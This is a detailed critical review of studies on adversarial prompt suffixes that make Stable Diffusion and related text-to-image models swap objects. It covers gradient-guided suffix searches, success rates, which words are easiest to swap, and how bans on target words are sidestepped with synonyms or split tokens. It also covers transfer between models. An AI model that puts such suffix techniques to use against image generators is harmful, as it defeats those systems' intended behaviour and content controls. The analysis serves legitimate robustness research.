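The experiments produced too many images for people to judge, so Shahgir and colleagues used InstructBLIP, a model that answers questions about images, to check each one against both the source prompt and the target prompt. They counted an image as a success only if it matched the target and not the source.

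To validate the classifier, InstructBLIP, three volunteers labelled 200 random samples by ticking each prompt that fitted the picture. Their pairwise agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.66 and 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. InstructBLIP's labels matched the volunteers' majority vote on success or failure 86% of the time. Its accuracy was 79% when it also had to separate images that matched only the source prompt from those that matched both prompts or neither.

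A similar model, LLaVA-1.5, reached 83% on the two-way test. The better of two CLIP models reached only 70%, even though Shahgir and colleagues chose its threshold to fit the volunteers' labels. This is a reason to be cautious about attack success rates that depend on CLIP scores, such as the 65% Shahariar and colleagues reported for nouns.

If the errors fall evenly across objects, an error rate of 14% is much too low to turn two equal success rates into 90% and 0%. But 200 samples aren't enough to tell whether InstructBLIP has trouble with a particular object. If it rarely recognised a horse in a lake, nearly every swan-to-horse attack would look like a failure. One of the proposed predictors, the target prompt's success rate without any suffix, can be used to check this.

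### Swaps that work one way, both ways or not at all

These are some of the results for HQ-Pairs on Stable Diffusion 2.1, with ten attacks in each direction:

| Scene | Swap | Success | Success in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming in a lake | Horse to swan | 90% | 0% |
| Dancing in the rain | Human to robot | 60% | 0% |
| Swimming in an aquarium | Fish to turtle | 90% | 0% |
| In the sky at sunset | Plane to hot air balloon | 80% | 0% |
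| On a mountain | Cabin to backpack | 90% | 20% |
| An owl in a forest or shopping mall | Forest to shopping mall | 70% | 0% |
| Reading a book in a library | Man to woman | 70% | 50% |
| With a treasure chest | Dragon to knight | 0% | 0% |

(For turtle to fish, Shahgir and colleagues also give a figure of 1.5%, which ten attacks can't produce.)

Ten attacks in each direction are enough to show the largest differences. If horse-to-swan and swan-to-horse were equally likely to succeed, a split as extreme as nine successes to none would appear about once in 8,000 comparisons. For human and robot, a split of six to none would appear about 1% of the time, which is less convincing because the pair was chosen from 50. The difference between 70% and 50% for the man and the woman could easily be due to chance.

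### Three possible predictors

The base success rate is the share of images that match the target prompt when Stable Diffusion receives that prompt without a suffix. Shahgir and colleagues measured it by generating 64 images per prompt. A generator that often fails to draw something when prompted for it directly will probably also often fail to draw it in response to a suffix.

The majority rule, which requires at least three of five images to match, strengthens this effect. A suffix that imitates the target prompt perfectly will pass about 99% of the time if the target's base success rate is 90%, half the time if the rate is 50%, and about 16% of the time if it is 30%.

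Many HQ-Pairs targets were harder to draw than the rules for the set suggest. The average base success rate was 82%, and 42 of the 100 targets were below 90%. The average for COCO-Pairs was about 70%. Even "a dragon guarding a treasure" gave inconsistent results.

The second predictor uses perplexity, which measures how improbable a sentence is according to a language model. For a sentence of n tokens, it is

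PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Here P is the probability that the language model assigns to each token given the ones before it. The perplexity difference is the target's perplexity minus the source's:

Δ₁ = PPL(target) − PPL(source)

Shahgir and colleagues expected natural-sounding targets to be easier, so a negative Δ₁ should have favoured the attack. In the aquarium example, however, fish to turtle was the direction that worked, even though its Δ₁ was about +149. They measured perplexity with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and got 93.36 for the fish sentence and 242.22 for the turtle sentence.

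The third predictor, the baseline distance difference, compares both prompts with a version that has no object. To make this version, Shahgir and colleagues replaced the noun with the padding token, which is "!" in Stable Diffusion 2.1. "A swan swimming in a lake" becomes "a ! swimming in a lake". The pictures from such a prompt give an idea of what the generator tends to draw in the scene when nobody names an object. If H gives a prompt's text embedding and B is the blanked prompt, the predictor is

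Δ₂ = cos(H(target), H(B)) − cos(H(source), H(B))

Δ₂ is −0.05 for fish to turtle and −0.1 for human to robot. Reversing a swap exchanges the two terms in Δ₂ and flips its sign, so turtle to fish has a Δ₂ of +0.05. In all seven one-way examples for which Shahgir and colleagues list Δ₂, the direction with the negative value succeeded more often.

### A problem with the sign

Shahgir and colleagues explain this by saying that objects closer to the baseline should be easier to add. But if cos means cosine similarity, as it does in their score function, the formula implies the opposite. Suppose the turtle prompt has a similarity of 0.85 to the blanked prompt and the fish prompt 0.90. The turtle is then further from the baseline, and Δ₂ for fish to turtle is 0.85 − 0.90 = −0.05.

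The explanation works if cos stands for cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity. With distances of 0.10 for the turtle and 0.15 for the fish, Δ₂ is again −0.05, but now the turtle is closer. The predictor's name suggests a distance, so the mistake seems more likely to be in the formula than in the explanation. The correlation with success holds either way, but what it means depends on whether cos is a similarity or a distance.

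The literal reading would mean that distinctive objects are easier to add and generic ones are easier to override. That could be true, since a robot, a turtle and a hot air balloon are arguably more distinctive than a human, a fish and a plane. The text encoder is public, so anyone could settle the question by embedding the fish, turtle and blanked prompts and comparing them.

A more direct test of the bias would be to generate a few hundred pictures from "a ! swimming in an aquarium" and count the fish and turtles. Shahgir and colleagues conclude that Stable Diffusion strongly favours turtles there and note that people would expect fish, but they illustrate blanked prompts only for the lake and the forest. The "!" used as a blank isn't completely neutral, because it is a real token with its own embedding, so the test would be worth repeating with a word such as "thing".

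### How well the predictors work

These are the correlations with the attack success rate for HQ-Pairs. Pearson's correlation measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, while Spearman's uses only the order of the values.

| Predictor | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Base success rate of the target | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Perplexity difference (Δ₁) | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Baseline distance difference (Δ₂) | −0.39 | −0.46 |

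Perplexity is no use here. The other two measures are modestly useful, as a straight-line fit accounts for about 15% of the variation with Δ₂ and 8% with the base success rate (the squares of their Pearson correlations).

The sign of Δ₂ is more informative than its correlation suggests. Attacks succeeded 40% of the time when it was negative and 12% when it was positive. Reversing a swap reverses the sign, so each of the 50 pairs contributes one direction to each group. Both groups therefore contain the same scenes and object pairs, and the difference can't come from one group having easier pairs.

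Shahgir and colleagues then combined Δ₂ with the base success rate, which they called high if it was at least 90%. The table gives the average attack success rate for each combination, with the number of source-target pairs in brackets:

| Base success rate | Δ₂ | HQ-Pairs, version 2.1 | COCO-Pairs, version 2.1 | HQ-Pairs, version 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Negative | 60.0% (27) | 34.9% (239) | 55.3% (19) |
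| High | Positive | 17.1% (31) | 21.3% (226) | 25.0% (24) |
| Low | Negative | 17.4% (23) | 12.9% (260) | 11.9% (31) |
| Low | Positive | 4.7% (19) | 8.7% (274) | 6.2% (26) |

The main difference, between 60% and 4.7%, is too large to be an accident of small samples, even though the two figures come from only 27 and 19 source-target pairs. In the worst case, where every pair either always works or never works, the standard error of this 55-point difference is about 11 points. The smaller differences are less certain. When the base success rate is low, the gap between 17.4% and 4.7% is only about 1.4 times its worst-case standard error.

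The 90% threshold is another weakness. In an earlier version of the paper, Shahgir and colleagues say they chose it using a "holdout set", but they don't describe that set, and the four cells contain all 100 pairs. They may therefore have chosen the threshold using some of the data they tested it on, which would exaggerate the differences between the cells. The threshold for Δ₂ is simply zero, so the comparison between 40% and 12% doesn't have this problem.

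COCO-Pairs are a fairer test because they appear only in the later version of the paper and use the same threshold. The same combinations rank first and last, but the difference between them falls from 55 points to 26. Shahgir and colleagues attribute the weaker result to flaws in the automatically generated pairs. Some of the original difference could also have come from a threshold that happened to suit the hand-made set.

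Most of the decline is in the effect of Δ₂. A negative Δ₂ multiplies the success rate by about 3.5 on HQ-Pairs, whether the base rate is high or low, but by only about 1.6 on COCO-Pairs. A high base success rate still multiplies it by about 2.5 on COCO-Pairs, down from 3.5 on HQ-Pairs. For an ordinary caption, then, whether Stable Diffusion can draw the target at all predicts success better than which object lies closer to the baseline.

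The base rate may predict attack success partly because the same classifier, InstructBLIP, judges the images for both. If it often misses a particular object, both rates will be low even when the generator draws that object well. Human labels for a few dozen targets with low base rates would show how often this happens.

### Model bias or a weak search?

A search can fail ten times even when a good suffix exists. Shahgir and colleagues recognise that an attack must be powerful for its failures to tell us about the model and not just the algorithm. Their attack succeeded only 26.4% of the time on HQ-Pairs and 18.9% on COCO-Pairs, so it isn't clearly powerful enough.

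Yang and colleagues' results with MMP-Attack suggest that a stronger method can remove much of the asymmetry. They attacked every pair of five objects in both directions, and 86.4% of the images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 showed the target without the source. Even if the easier direction of each pair had worked in every image, the harder direction would still have averaged 72.8% (2 × 86.4 − 100). Few pairs, then, could have always worked in one direction and never in the other. But their source prompts were as simple as "a photo of car", and none of the five objects was a swan or a robot. The asymmetry might remain under a stronger attack when the prompt describes a whole scene.

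Δ₂ can't separate the two explanations, because it uses the same text embeddings as the search. It may predict which swaps are easy for this search without measuring what the U-Net tends to draw. The final scores would help, and they are directly comparable because the score treats both directions alike. If the swan-to-horse runs ended with scores as high as the horse-to-swan runs, the search worked and the U-Net still drew a swan. If they ended much lower, either the search failed to find a good suffix or none exists for that encoder. Shahgir and colleagues report success rates but not these scores.

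It is also unclear whether the target or the source makes a swap difficult. A horse might be hard to add to a lake, or a swan might be hard to remove from one, and Δ₂ combines both effects in one number. The suffix can't change the hidden state of "swan", so a word with an unusually strong influence on the picture could prevent a swap to almost any target. Removal attacks would test this, because they only penalise similarity to the source. If swans are much harder to remove than horses, the source is at least part of the explanation.

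A larger experiment could attack every ordered pair of, say, ten animals in the same lake. Each animal would be the source nine times and the target nine times, enough to estimate how hard it is to remove and how hard it is to add. Any asymmetry not accounted for by those two estimates would have to come from particular pairs of animals.

### Evidence from newer work

Shahgir and colleagues leave open whether generators other than Stable Diffusion have the same asymmetry. Recent tests show that newer systems are still vulnerable to adversarial prompts. Glentis, Tsaknakis and colleagues (2026), in *RT2I-Bench*, found that the most effective attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time on most of the systems they tested. But an overall rate like this doesn't measure asymmetry, since a pair that works 60% of the time in both directions has the same average as one that works 100% of the time one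 way and 20% the other.

Gangadharan, Nascimento and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of bias in *An Adversarial-Attack Approach to Assess Bias in Text-to-Image Models*. They added positive or negative connotations to prompts and found that small changes could alter how six models portrayed demographic groups. Each model produced only one image per prompt (54 prompts and 324 images in total), so random starting noise could account for some of the changes. The experiment supports the idea that a few words can expose a model's tendencies, but it doesn't test whether those tendencies make an object easier to add than to replace.

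## Which words can be swapped, and what the suffix tokens contribute

Horse and swan are both nouns, as were the targets in all six earlier attacks that Shahariar and colleagues reviewed. They ran the gradient-guided search on five other parts of speech and found that nouns were by far the easiest to swap. They also analyzed successful suffixes to find out which tokens mattered, which helps test whether the search does little more than append the target's name to the prompt.

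### Six parts of speech

The 600 prompt pairs use 20 MS-COCO captions for each part of speech, and each caption has five target prompts that differ from it by one word. A program gathered possible replacements (antonyms, words that a language model suggested for the gap, and words with distant CLIP embeddings) and kept those that gave the most natural sentences. An annotator then checked all 600 targets and changed the replacement word in 97 of them.

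They attacked each pair five times on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with ten suffix tokens and shortlists of 256. They ran the experiment once with every token allowed and once with the target word and all its substrings barred.

| Part of speech | Success, target word allowed | Success, target word barred | Annotators saw the target | Annotators saw the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 65% | 51% | 87% | 13% |
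| Proper noun | 40% | 31% | 53% | 47% |
| Adjective | 29% | 24% | 33% | 67% |
| Verb | 15% | 12% | 27% | 73% |
| Numeral | 13% | 11% | 13% | 20% |
| Adverb | 3% | 1% | 7% | 93% |

The success rates are out of 100 pairs. For the last two columns, two annotators looked at seven images for each of 15 pairs per part of speech, with the target word allowed.

Nouns rank well ahead of the other word types, but the order of the rest is less certain. The gap between proper nouns and adjectives is only about 1.6 times its standard error, and the gap between verbs and numerals is negligible. Each caption appears in five pairs, so the standard errors understate the uncertainty.

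The 65% for nouns isn't comparable with the 26.4% that Shahgir and colleagues reported for single attacks, because here a pair counted as a success if any of its five runs worked. To reach 65% in five tries, the average success rate of a single run must be at least

1 − 0.35^(1/5) ≈ 19%

A single run on a noun succeeded somewhere between 19% and 65% of the time, and the published figures don't narrow that range further.

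The CLIP-based judge is another reason for caution. An image counted only if its CLIP score for the target prompt exceeded its score for the other prompt by more than 3.41. Shahariar and colleagues took this threshold from the earlier study, which used the matching value, 0.0341, for the least accurate of its four judges. That judge agreed with volunteers on only 68% of images. However, the annotators ranked the six parts of speech in the same order as CLIP, so the order is more trustworthy than the percentages.

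### Targets that don't show up in a picture

Numerals and adverbs probably fail for reasons that have little to do with suffixes. Stable Diffusion is bad at counting. When Shahariar and colleagues asked for five birds, they got three, four, or more than five, and prompts for one to ten bears, cows or sheep also produced the wrong number. Even a suffix that imitated the target prompt perfectly would often fail to produce the right number. Poor counting also explains why the annotators thought most of the numeral images matched neither prompt.

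Swapping an adverb may not visibly change the image. Changing "a bench that is beautifully shaded by a tree" to "partly shaded" hardly affects the picture, so no judge could tell a successful attack from a failed one. A low success rate for such pairs is therefore almost no evidence of how well the model resists the attack. Measuring each target's base success rate, as Shahgir and colleagues did for nouns, would show how many of these swaps were possible.

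Verbs are more puzzling, because Stable Diffusion can draw a bear lying down. Shahariar and colleagues plotted the prompts' text embeddings and found that the source and target prompts were very close together for verbs, numerals and adverbs, but further apart for the other three parts of speech. They argue that this closeness makes it hard for the search to move from the source prompt to the target.

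That can't be the whole explanation. With equal weights, the entity-swap score depends on the difference between the target and source embeddings (both scaled to length 1). Halving that difference halves every candidate's score and every gradient, so the same candidates still score highest. The problem more likely arises after the search. A suffix also moves the embedding in directions that don't affect the score, and these movements could easily outweigh the small difference between "walking" and "lying" in the embedding the U-Net receives.

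### Does the suffix just name the target?

The suffix often contains the target word or a related one. Shahgir and colleagues print six suffixes in a table of one-way swaps. Two contain the exact target ("robot" and "backpack"), two contain the target's main noun ("balloon" and "mall"), and two contain a related word ("tortoise" for a turtle and "pumpkin" for a jack o'lantern).

Barring the target word doesn't stop the attack. When the token "castle" was barred from an attack meant to turn a backpack on a mountain into a castle, the search used "palace", "chateau" or "fort", or spelled the word in pieces as "cast le". The paper reports that the attack remained just as effective but gives no success rate.

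Shahariar and colleagues measured the effect of banning the target word from the suffix and found that it modestly reduced success. Over all six parts of speech, the number of successful pairs fell from 165 to 130, a drop of about a fifth. The ban also covered every substring of the target, so the suffix couldn't spell it in pieces, but synonyms were still available. Among the successful suffixes they show, the one that makes a walking polar bear lie down includes "rests" and "lounging", and the one that turns blue graffiti pink includes "sakura", the Japanese word for cherry blossom.

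A ban on synonyms is hard to get right. For the target "dog", the filter that Yang and colleagues used with MMP-Attack removed "cat", "horse" and "dad" but left "terrier" and "chihuahua", and all eight of their dog suffixes contain a breed or the word "mutt". Of their 40 suffixes, 38 name a kind or an example of the target, on a generous count that includes car makes, knife brands and people's names.

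The target is a bird in both exceptions. One of them, the suffix "rwby migration reed mone", makes Stable Diffusion 1.4 generate pictures of birds from the prompt "a photo of car". Yang and colleagues describe all four tokens as unrelated to birds, and when they added each token on its own, the model still generated cars.

This is the best evidence that a suffix can do more than name its target, but it is weaker than it looks. Birds migrate and live among reeds, so at least two of the tokens have some connection to the subject. The tokens could also fail alone and work together without any special interaction between them. Suppose the picture changes only when the suffix shifts the embedding by 1 unit towards the target, and each token contributes 0.3. One token would fall short, but four would add up to 1.2.

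Meaning does seem to be necessary. When Shahariar and colleagues added 5, 20 and 50 ASCII or non-alphabetic characters to prompts with an adjective as the target, the pictures didn't change. Nouns may also matter most, at least in video generation. *T2VAttack* (2025) inserted single words into prompts for video generators and found that nouns were heavily over-represented among the words that most changed a video's content. Nouns and verbs both contributed when the aim was to disturb its motion.

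Shahariar and colleagues also tested whether a suffix has to be encoded together with the prompt. They encoded the two separately, joined the embeddings and generated images from the result. The images still matched the target, and they report the same outcome for all their successful attacks. The suffix must therefore carry a description of the target by itself. However, the test is easier than a real attack in one respect, because encoding the suffix alone keeps out information about the original word that would normally pass into the suffix's hidden states.

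If the suffix is mostly a description, a search may be unnecessary. Yang and colleagues say that adding the target's name to the prompt doesn't work, but they don't report how often they tried it or what the pictures showed. A proper control would compare three suffixes on the same pairs: the target word once, the target word repeated to fill every position, and the result of the search. Without that control, we can't tell whether the extra tokens do something subtle or just strengthen the effect of a target word such as "robot".

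### How many of the tokens matter

Shahariar and colleagues define critical tokens as those whose removal makes the attack fail. To find them, they took each successful ten-token suffix and replaced every possible combination of its tokens with end tokens. That gives 1,023 shortened versions. They generated an image for each one and asked BLIP, a model that answers questions about images, whether it matched the target prompt. These are the average numbers of critical tokens they report:

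| Part of speech | Target word allowed | Successful pairs | Target word barred | Successful pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 7.8 | 65 | 8.9 | 51 |
| Proper noun | 8.2 | 40 | 8.9 | 31 |
| Adjective | 7.9 | 29 | 9.0 | 24 |
| Verb | 8.2 | 15 | 9.0 | 12 |
| Numeral | 8.6 | 13 | 9.2 | 11 |
| Adverb | 9.0 | 3 | 10.0 | 1 |

It isn't clear what these numbers count. The paper describes the critical tokens as "the combination with the fewest tokens replaced" that makes the attack fail. Taken literally, this means that a suffix with eight critical tokens could have any seven of its ten tokens replaced and still work, which would make it remarkably robust.

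But Shahariar and colleagues also argue that some parts of speech are hard to attack because their suffixes depend on more critical tokens. That makes sense only if a critical set is the smallest set that keeps the attack working. A suffix with eight critical tokens would then be fragile, because it would fail if it lost any three of its tokens.

A second experiment in the paper helps to decide between the two readings. It removed the critical tokens in every possible combination, left the other tokens alone, and averaged the success rate. A set of eight tokens has 255 such combinations. On the literal reading, only removing all eight should break the suffix, so 254 of the 255 shortened versions (99.6%) would still work. On the other reading, a version must keep at least eight of the original ten tokens to have any chance of working. Only the 36 combinations that remove one or two tokens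 allow this, so the success rate could be at most 14%.

The reported average for nouns was 19.5%. Suffixes with only seven critical tokens could reach nearly 50%, so this average is compatible with the second reading but far from what we would expect under the first. The one successful adverb suffix with the target word barred is clearer evidence. It had ten critical tokens, and its success rate after removals was zero. If the attack had survived the loss of any nine tokens, that rate would have been almost 100%.

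So the suffixes were probably fragile, and most needed nearly all their tokens. Nouns needed about one more token when the target word was banned, which is also consistent with this, since other tokens then had to make up for the missing word.

The method may exaggerate how fragile the suffixes are. Replacing a token in the middle of a suffix puts an end token before the remaining words, and CLIP's training captions never continued after an end token. Some suffixes may have failed because of this odd input rather than the loss of a useful word. Some suffixes still work after being shortened, as Shahgir and colleagues' "chained porsche" did.

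*Follow the Flow* found a very different pattern in ordinary prompts. When the encoder splits a word or name into several tokens, one or two of them usually carry the whole meaning. In "pelican", which splits into "pe", "lic" and "an", only the hidden state for "lic" produces a pelican. Masking all the tokens that couldn't represent their word or name left about 98% of previously correct images correct.

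However, they masked the tokens after encoding, when each one had already passed information to the others. Shahariar and colleagues replaced tokens before encoding, which also removes whatever those tokens would have passed on. A suffix token might therefore be critical because it affects later hidden states, including the end token's, even if its own hidden state is useless. Repeating the suffix experiment with masking after the encoder would separate the two effects.

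The link between critical tokens and success rates is also weak. Adjectives needed fewer critical tokens than proper nouns but succeeded less often. The adverb averages are based on only three successes with the target word allowed and one with it barred. Excluding adverbs, the average number of critical tokens ranges from 7.8 to 8.6 with the target word allowed and from 8.9 to 9.2 with it barred.

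Even a strong link between a swap's difficulty and its number of critical tokens would not show which causes the other. Shahariar and colleagues conclude that a swap is hard because it needs many tokens to work together. But they could count critical tokens only in successful attacks, and a success on a hard pair may be narrow. If a suffix barely produces the target image, removing almost any token will undo the swap, so almost every token will count as critical.

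### When both things appear

Some attacks add the target without removing the original, which Shahariar and colleagues call content fusion. An attack meant to change a car into a motorcycle may produce both, and one meant to change a Santa costume into a Halloween costume may produce a Santa costume in Halloween colours.

They suggest that fusion helps explain why success rates differ between parts of speech, because fusion is rarer where the success rate is lower. They connect this to critical tokens, but a simpler explanation is that some contents can't appear in the same picture. A street can hold both a car and a motorcycle, but one person can't be standing and lying down at the same time, and a bowl can't hold exactly three apples and exactly five.

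Fusion probably wasn't common either. Annotators could tick a separate box for each prompt, including both. Yet when the target word was allowed, the source and target percentages add up to exactly 100% for every part of speech except numerals. Frequent fusion should have pushed some of these totals above 100%, unless annotators ticked only the closer prompt. Pictures with both objects were also rare in Yang and colleagues' tests.

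Fusion should lower the measured success rate. A picture with a car and a motorcycle matches both prompts about equally well, so its CLIP scores for the two prompts are close. A suffix can then fail the test even though it added the object the attacker wanted.

### Why colours are awkward

Colours seem to be the hardest adjectives to swap. Shahgir and colleagues tried to turn "a red car on a city road" blue, and every attempt failed. They had similar trouble with red and purple backpacks and with white and black swans. Other adjectives were easier to swap. Swaps between a sapling and a towering tree, or between a roaring and a sleeping lion, often worked in at least one direction.

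Shahariar and colleagues did turn a white swan black. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result, because they attacked a different version of Stable Diffusion from the one in the earlier study's main experiments, used ten tokens instead of five, and needed only one success in five runs. They also give the same swap as an example of fusion, where the swan comes out partly black and partly white, so the result evidently depends on the suffix. Their 29% rate for adjectives combines colours with changes such as "curly" to "bushy", so the rate for colours alone could be much lower.

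Part of the problem may be that CLIP processes words in order, so the hidden state for "car" can't contain any information about a suffix that comes after it. This may matter more for "blue", a colour that something in the picture has to take on, than for "robot", which is a complete object.

Even the original colour may not be stored with the object. *Follow the Flow* found that the hidden state for "dog" in "a green dog" carried no visual information about green, though its main results are for FLUX, which uses a different text encoder. The U-Net then has to match colours to objects, and it can match them incorrectly. *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* (2026), which describes a way to choose an image's starting noise, found that favouring the adjectives in a prompt often made their colours bleed into the background.

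If the same thing happens with suffixes, many failed attacks on the red car should have added blue to the road, the sky or part of the bodywork. Comparing the amount of blue on the car and elsewhere in the image, with and without the suffix, would show whether the search failed to add blue or added it in the wrong place.

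## Whether a suffix works on other prompts and other models

Yang and colleagues' suffixes often worked on source objects that weren't used in the search, which is a form of universality. It is less clear whether suffixes also transfer to other models. Two papers found that they don't transfer between Stable Diffusion 1 and 2.1, while a third reports that they do more than half the time.

### One suffix, several source objects

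Yang and colleagues noticed that MMP-Attack's search found similar tokens for the target "bird" even when the source objects differed. Three of the four suffixes for Stable Diffusion 1.4 contain "rwby". The search found one of these, "wild blers rwby migrant", for a photo of a person, but the suffix also produced birds when they added it to prompts for a car, a dog and a knife.

They then tested all 20 suffixes for version 1.4, each on the three source objects that its own search hadn't used. Each suffix produced 300 images, and an image counted only if it showed the target without the source. These are the success rates for the suffixes whose searches started from a bird, a dog or a knife:

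| Search started from | Target: car | Person | Bird | Dog | Knife |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 66.0% | 76.7% | – | 62.0% | 80.7% |
| Dog | 39.7% | 99.0% | 69.3% | – | 68.0% |
| Knife | 34.0% | 63.0% | 81.3% | 86.3% | – |

These 12 suffixes average 69%, compared with 81.8% for the full set of 20 on their original source objects, so changing the object seems to lower the average success rate only modestly. But the rates vary widely between suffixes. "Hall actor transitions denzel" replaced a car, a bird or a knife with a person almost every time, while "wartime neglected automotive wagon" successfully swapped in a car only about a third of the time. The published rates combine both conditions, so they don't show whether a swap failed because the car didn't appear or because the original object stayed.

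MMP-Attack's loss has no term for the source, which helps explain why its suffixes work on several objects. Little in the loss favors a suffix that only works on knives. The entity-swap score does include a source term, which could make its suffixes more specific.

Even so, Shahariar and colleagues, who used the entity-swap score, found suffixes that work on several prompts. One suffix produced a motorcycle from prompts about a plane, a car and a bird, and another produced a blue cup from prompts for red, yellow and orange ones. They give examples but no success rates, so it isn't clear how much the extra term matters.

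Yang and colleagues' prompts also differed only in the noun. A suffix that works on four such prompts might still fail on "a human dancing in the rain", where more words influence the image.

### What separate encoding adds

Shahariar and colleagues explain universality with their separate-encoding test, in which a suffix encoded apart from the prompt still produced the target. A suffix encoded this way has the same hidden states whatever the prompt, so if those states can turn a white swan black, they might also turn a red swan black.

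But the other half of the joined embedding still changes with the prompt, and some prompts will draw more of the U-Net's attention away from the suffix. The paper doesn't specify whether the prompt's own end token stayed in the joined embedding. If it did, it would have encoded a white swan without any influence from the suffix, making the test harder than a real attack in that respect.

A larger version of the test could measure how much the source prompt interferes with the suffix. It would add one suffix to 100 unrelated prompts, encoding each prompt and the suffix together in one run and separately in the other. If separate encoding gave a much higher success rate, information from the source prompt must have been weakening the suffix inside the encoder.

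### Two reports of no transfer and one of transfer

Shahgir and colleagues report that suffixes didn't transfer between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 in either direction, and that neither version's suffixes worked on OpenAI's DALL·E 3. Shahariar and colleagues found that suffixes from Stable Diffusion 1.5 failed on 2.1 but worked on 1.4. Neither paper reports success rates or the number of suffixes tested. The two results aren't fully independent, because the papers share a researcher and use much the same search.

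Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 have the same CLIP text encoder, so a suffix produces the same embedding in both, and only the U-Net differs. Version 2.1 has an OpenCLIP encoder instead. Shahgir and colleagues say that the two encoders have the same architecture and number of parameters, and conclude that training data is probably the main reason suffixes don't transfer. But the encoder in 2.1 is larger, with 1,024 numbers per hidden state instead of 768 and about twice as many layers, so either training data or size could be responsible.

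Yang and colleagues did measure transfer, using 20 suffixes in each direction and 100 images per suffix:

| Suffixes from | Tested on | Source gone | Source gone and target present | Same suffixes on their own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.1 | 72.3% | 50.4% | 81.8% |
| 2.1 | 1.4 | 71.3% | 66.8% | 86.4% |

The transferred suffixes succeeded more often than the ones GCG found for the tested model itself, which succeeded in 29.9% of images on version 2.1 and 43.2% on version 1.4. With 20 suffixes, the standard error of each transfer rate is at most about 11 percentage points, so the difference between the two transfer directions could be chance. Both rates are still far above zero.

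Suffixes moved from 1.4 to 2.1 also produced more images that showed neither the source nor the target, about 22% compared with under 5% in the other direction. Some suffixes for 1.4 may rely on associations that only its encoder has learned. Two of the four bird suffixes for 1.4 don't name a bird, while every bird suffix for 2.1 contains "tern" or "finch", which both encoders probably associate with birds. Transfer rates for individual suffixes would test this, but Yang and colleagues published only the averages.

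### Why the papers might disagree

The rule for counting successes explains only part of the conflict. A suffix that works in half of its images passes Shahgir and colleagues' majority rule half the time, so transfer as strong as Yang and colleagues found would still show up. Weaker transfer would barely show up, because a suffix that works in 20% of images passes only about 6% of the time.

Shahgir and colleagues' suffixes were also much less successful to begin with, at 21.8% on version 1.4 and 26.4% on 2.1. Yang and colleagues' suffixes kept 62% of their success rate when moved from 1.4 to 2.1 and 77% in the other direction. If Shahgir and colleagues' suffixes kept the same proportions, their expected transfer rates would be about 13% and 20%. At the 13% rate, ten suffixes chosen at random would all fail to transfer from 1.4 to 2.1 about a quarter of the time.

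If Shahgir and colleagues tested only suffixes that had already succeeded on their own model, even five failures in a row would happen less than 1% of the time at a transfer rate of 62%. They don't say how they chose the suffixes, so it's hard to know how much weight their result deserves.

The losses may matter more. Padding probably accounts for most of the entity-swap score, and versions 1.4 and 2.1 use different padding tokens, so a suffix could score highly by changing the padding in a way that has no equivalent in the other model. Yang and colleagues' reference picture probably favours suffixes that describe the target's appearance.

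Restricting the vocabulary to whole English words could also help. "Terrier" should have much the same meaning in both encoders, but a fragment such as "dly" (from one of Shahgir and colleagues' suffixes) may not. Such fragments can't easily explain a complete failure, however, because the suffixes often also contain the target word, such as "robot", whose meaning both encoders should capture.

Yang and colleagues also used simpler prompts, which could matter because a suffix that is slightly weaker after transfer might still work on a prompt for a photo of one object but not on a prompt for a whole scene.

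Overall, Yang and colleagues' results are good evidence that suffixes can transfer between these two models. The other reports suggest only that some don't.

There is less evidence on DALL·E 3. Yang and colleagues show two successes, from a person to a bird and from a knife to a dog, but don't give the number of attempts. If most attempts fail, these successes are compatible with Shahgir and colleagues' failures. DALL·E 3 also rewrites prompts before generating images. The rewriting step may turn a suffix containing "terriers" into a plain request for a dog, in which case the success would reveal little about the image model.

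### An experiment that could settle it

The most useful experiment would cross the two losses with the two vocabularies, using the same GCG search and the same pairs of prompts:

| Loss | All tokens | Whole English words |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden states, text target | Closest to Shahgir and colleagues | Untested |
| Pooled embedding, mostly image target | Untested | Closest to Yang and colleagues |

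Half of the prompts should describe simple photos and half should describe scenes. The experiment would find suffixes for each model, keep those that succeed on that model, and use each one to generate 100 images with the other model. The same judge should check every image, and the results should include the share of successful images and the share of suffixes that pass the majority rule.

It also needs a control, such as "terrier" repeated four times, to show whether optimised suffixes transfer simply because they name the target.

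A first step that takes less compute could be to run each finished suffix through the other model's encoder, without generating images, and check whether its score is still high. If the score drops sharply, transfer fails at the encoder. If the score stays high but the picture doesn't change, the U-Net is the more likely reason.

### Using a suffix to identify a model

A suffix that works on only one model can help customers check which model an online service is running. A service might claim to run an expensive image generator while secretly using a cheaper one. *Verify Claimed Text-to-Image Models via Boundary-Aware Prompt Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the claimed model's owner can prepare a prompt for this check.

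The method looks for prompts on the border between two concepts. To show that this border varies, Zhao and colleagues blended the embeddings of "a photo of a corgi dog" and "a photo of a bagel" in steps of 5% and generated ten images at each step. Every model eventually switched from corgis to bagels, but the range in which it drew a mixture of the two was different:

| Model | Share of bagel in the blend when results were mixed |
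|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 35–65% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 45–70% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 50–65% |
| Openjourney | 50–80% |
| Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 | 60–75% |

At 40% bagel, only version 2.1 gives mixed results, so that blend would identify it. No blend in this table would identify version 1.4, because its whole range lies inside Stable Diffusion XL's. Customers also can't submit a blended embedding to a service that accepts only text. Zhao and colleagues therefore search for a more distinctive border and a real prompt close to it:

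1. Use GCG to find an eight-token suffix that moves the prompt's embedding away from the original. After each step, generate an image and ask a vision-language model whether it still matches the original prompt. Stop at the first image that doesn't, and keep the prompts from just before and just after the change.
2. Blend the embeddings of these two prompts, and repeatedly halve the interval between them to find the point where the image changes.
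3. Run GCG again to find a suffix whose embedding is as close as possible to that point.

The owner does this for ten starting prompts and keeps the result whose images vary most in CLIP score. Each prompt took about 159 seconds on one graphics card, so all ten took roughly 27 minutes.

The customer then generates ten images with the chosen prompt. If r is the share that no longer match the original prompt, the consistency score is

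C = |2r − 1|

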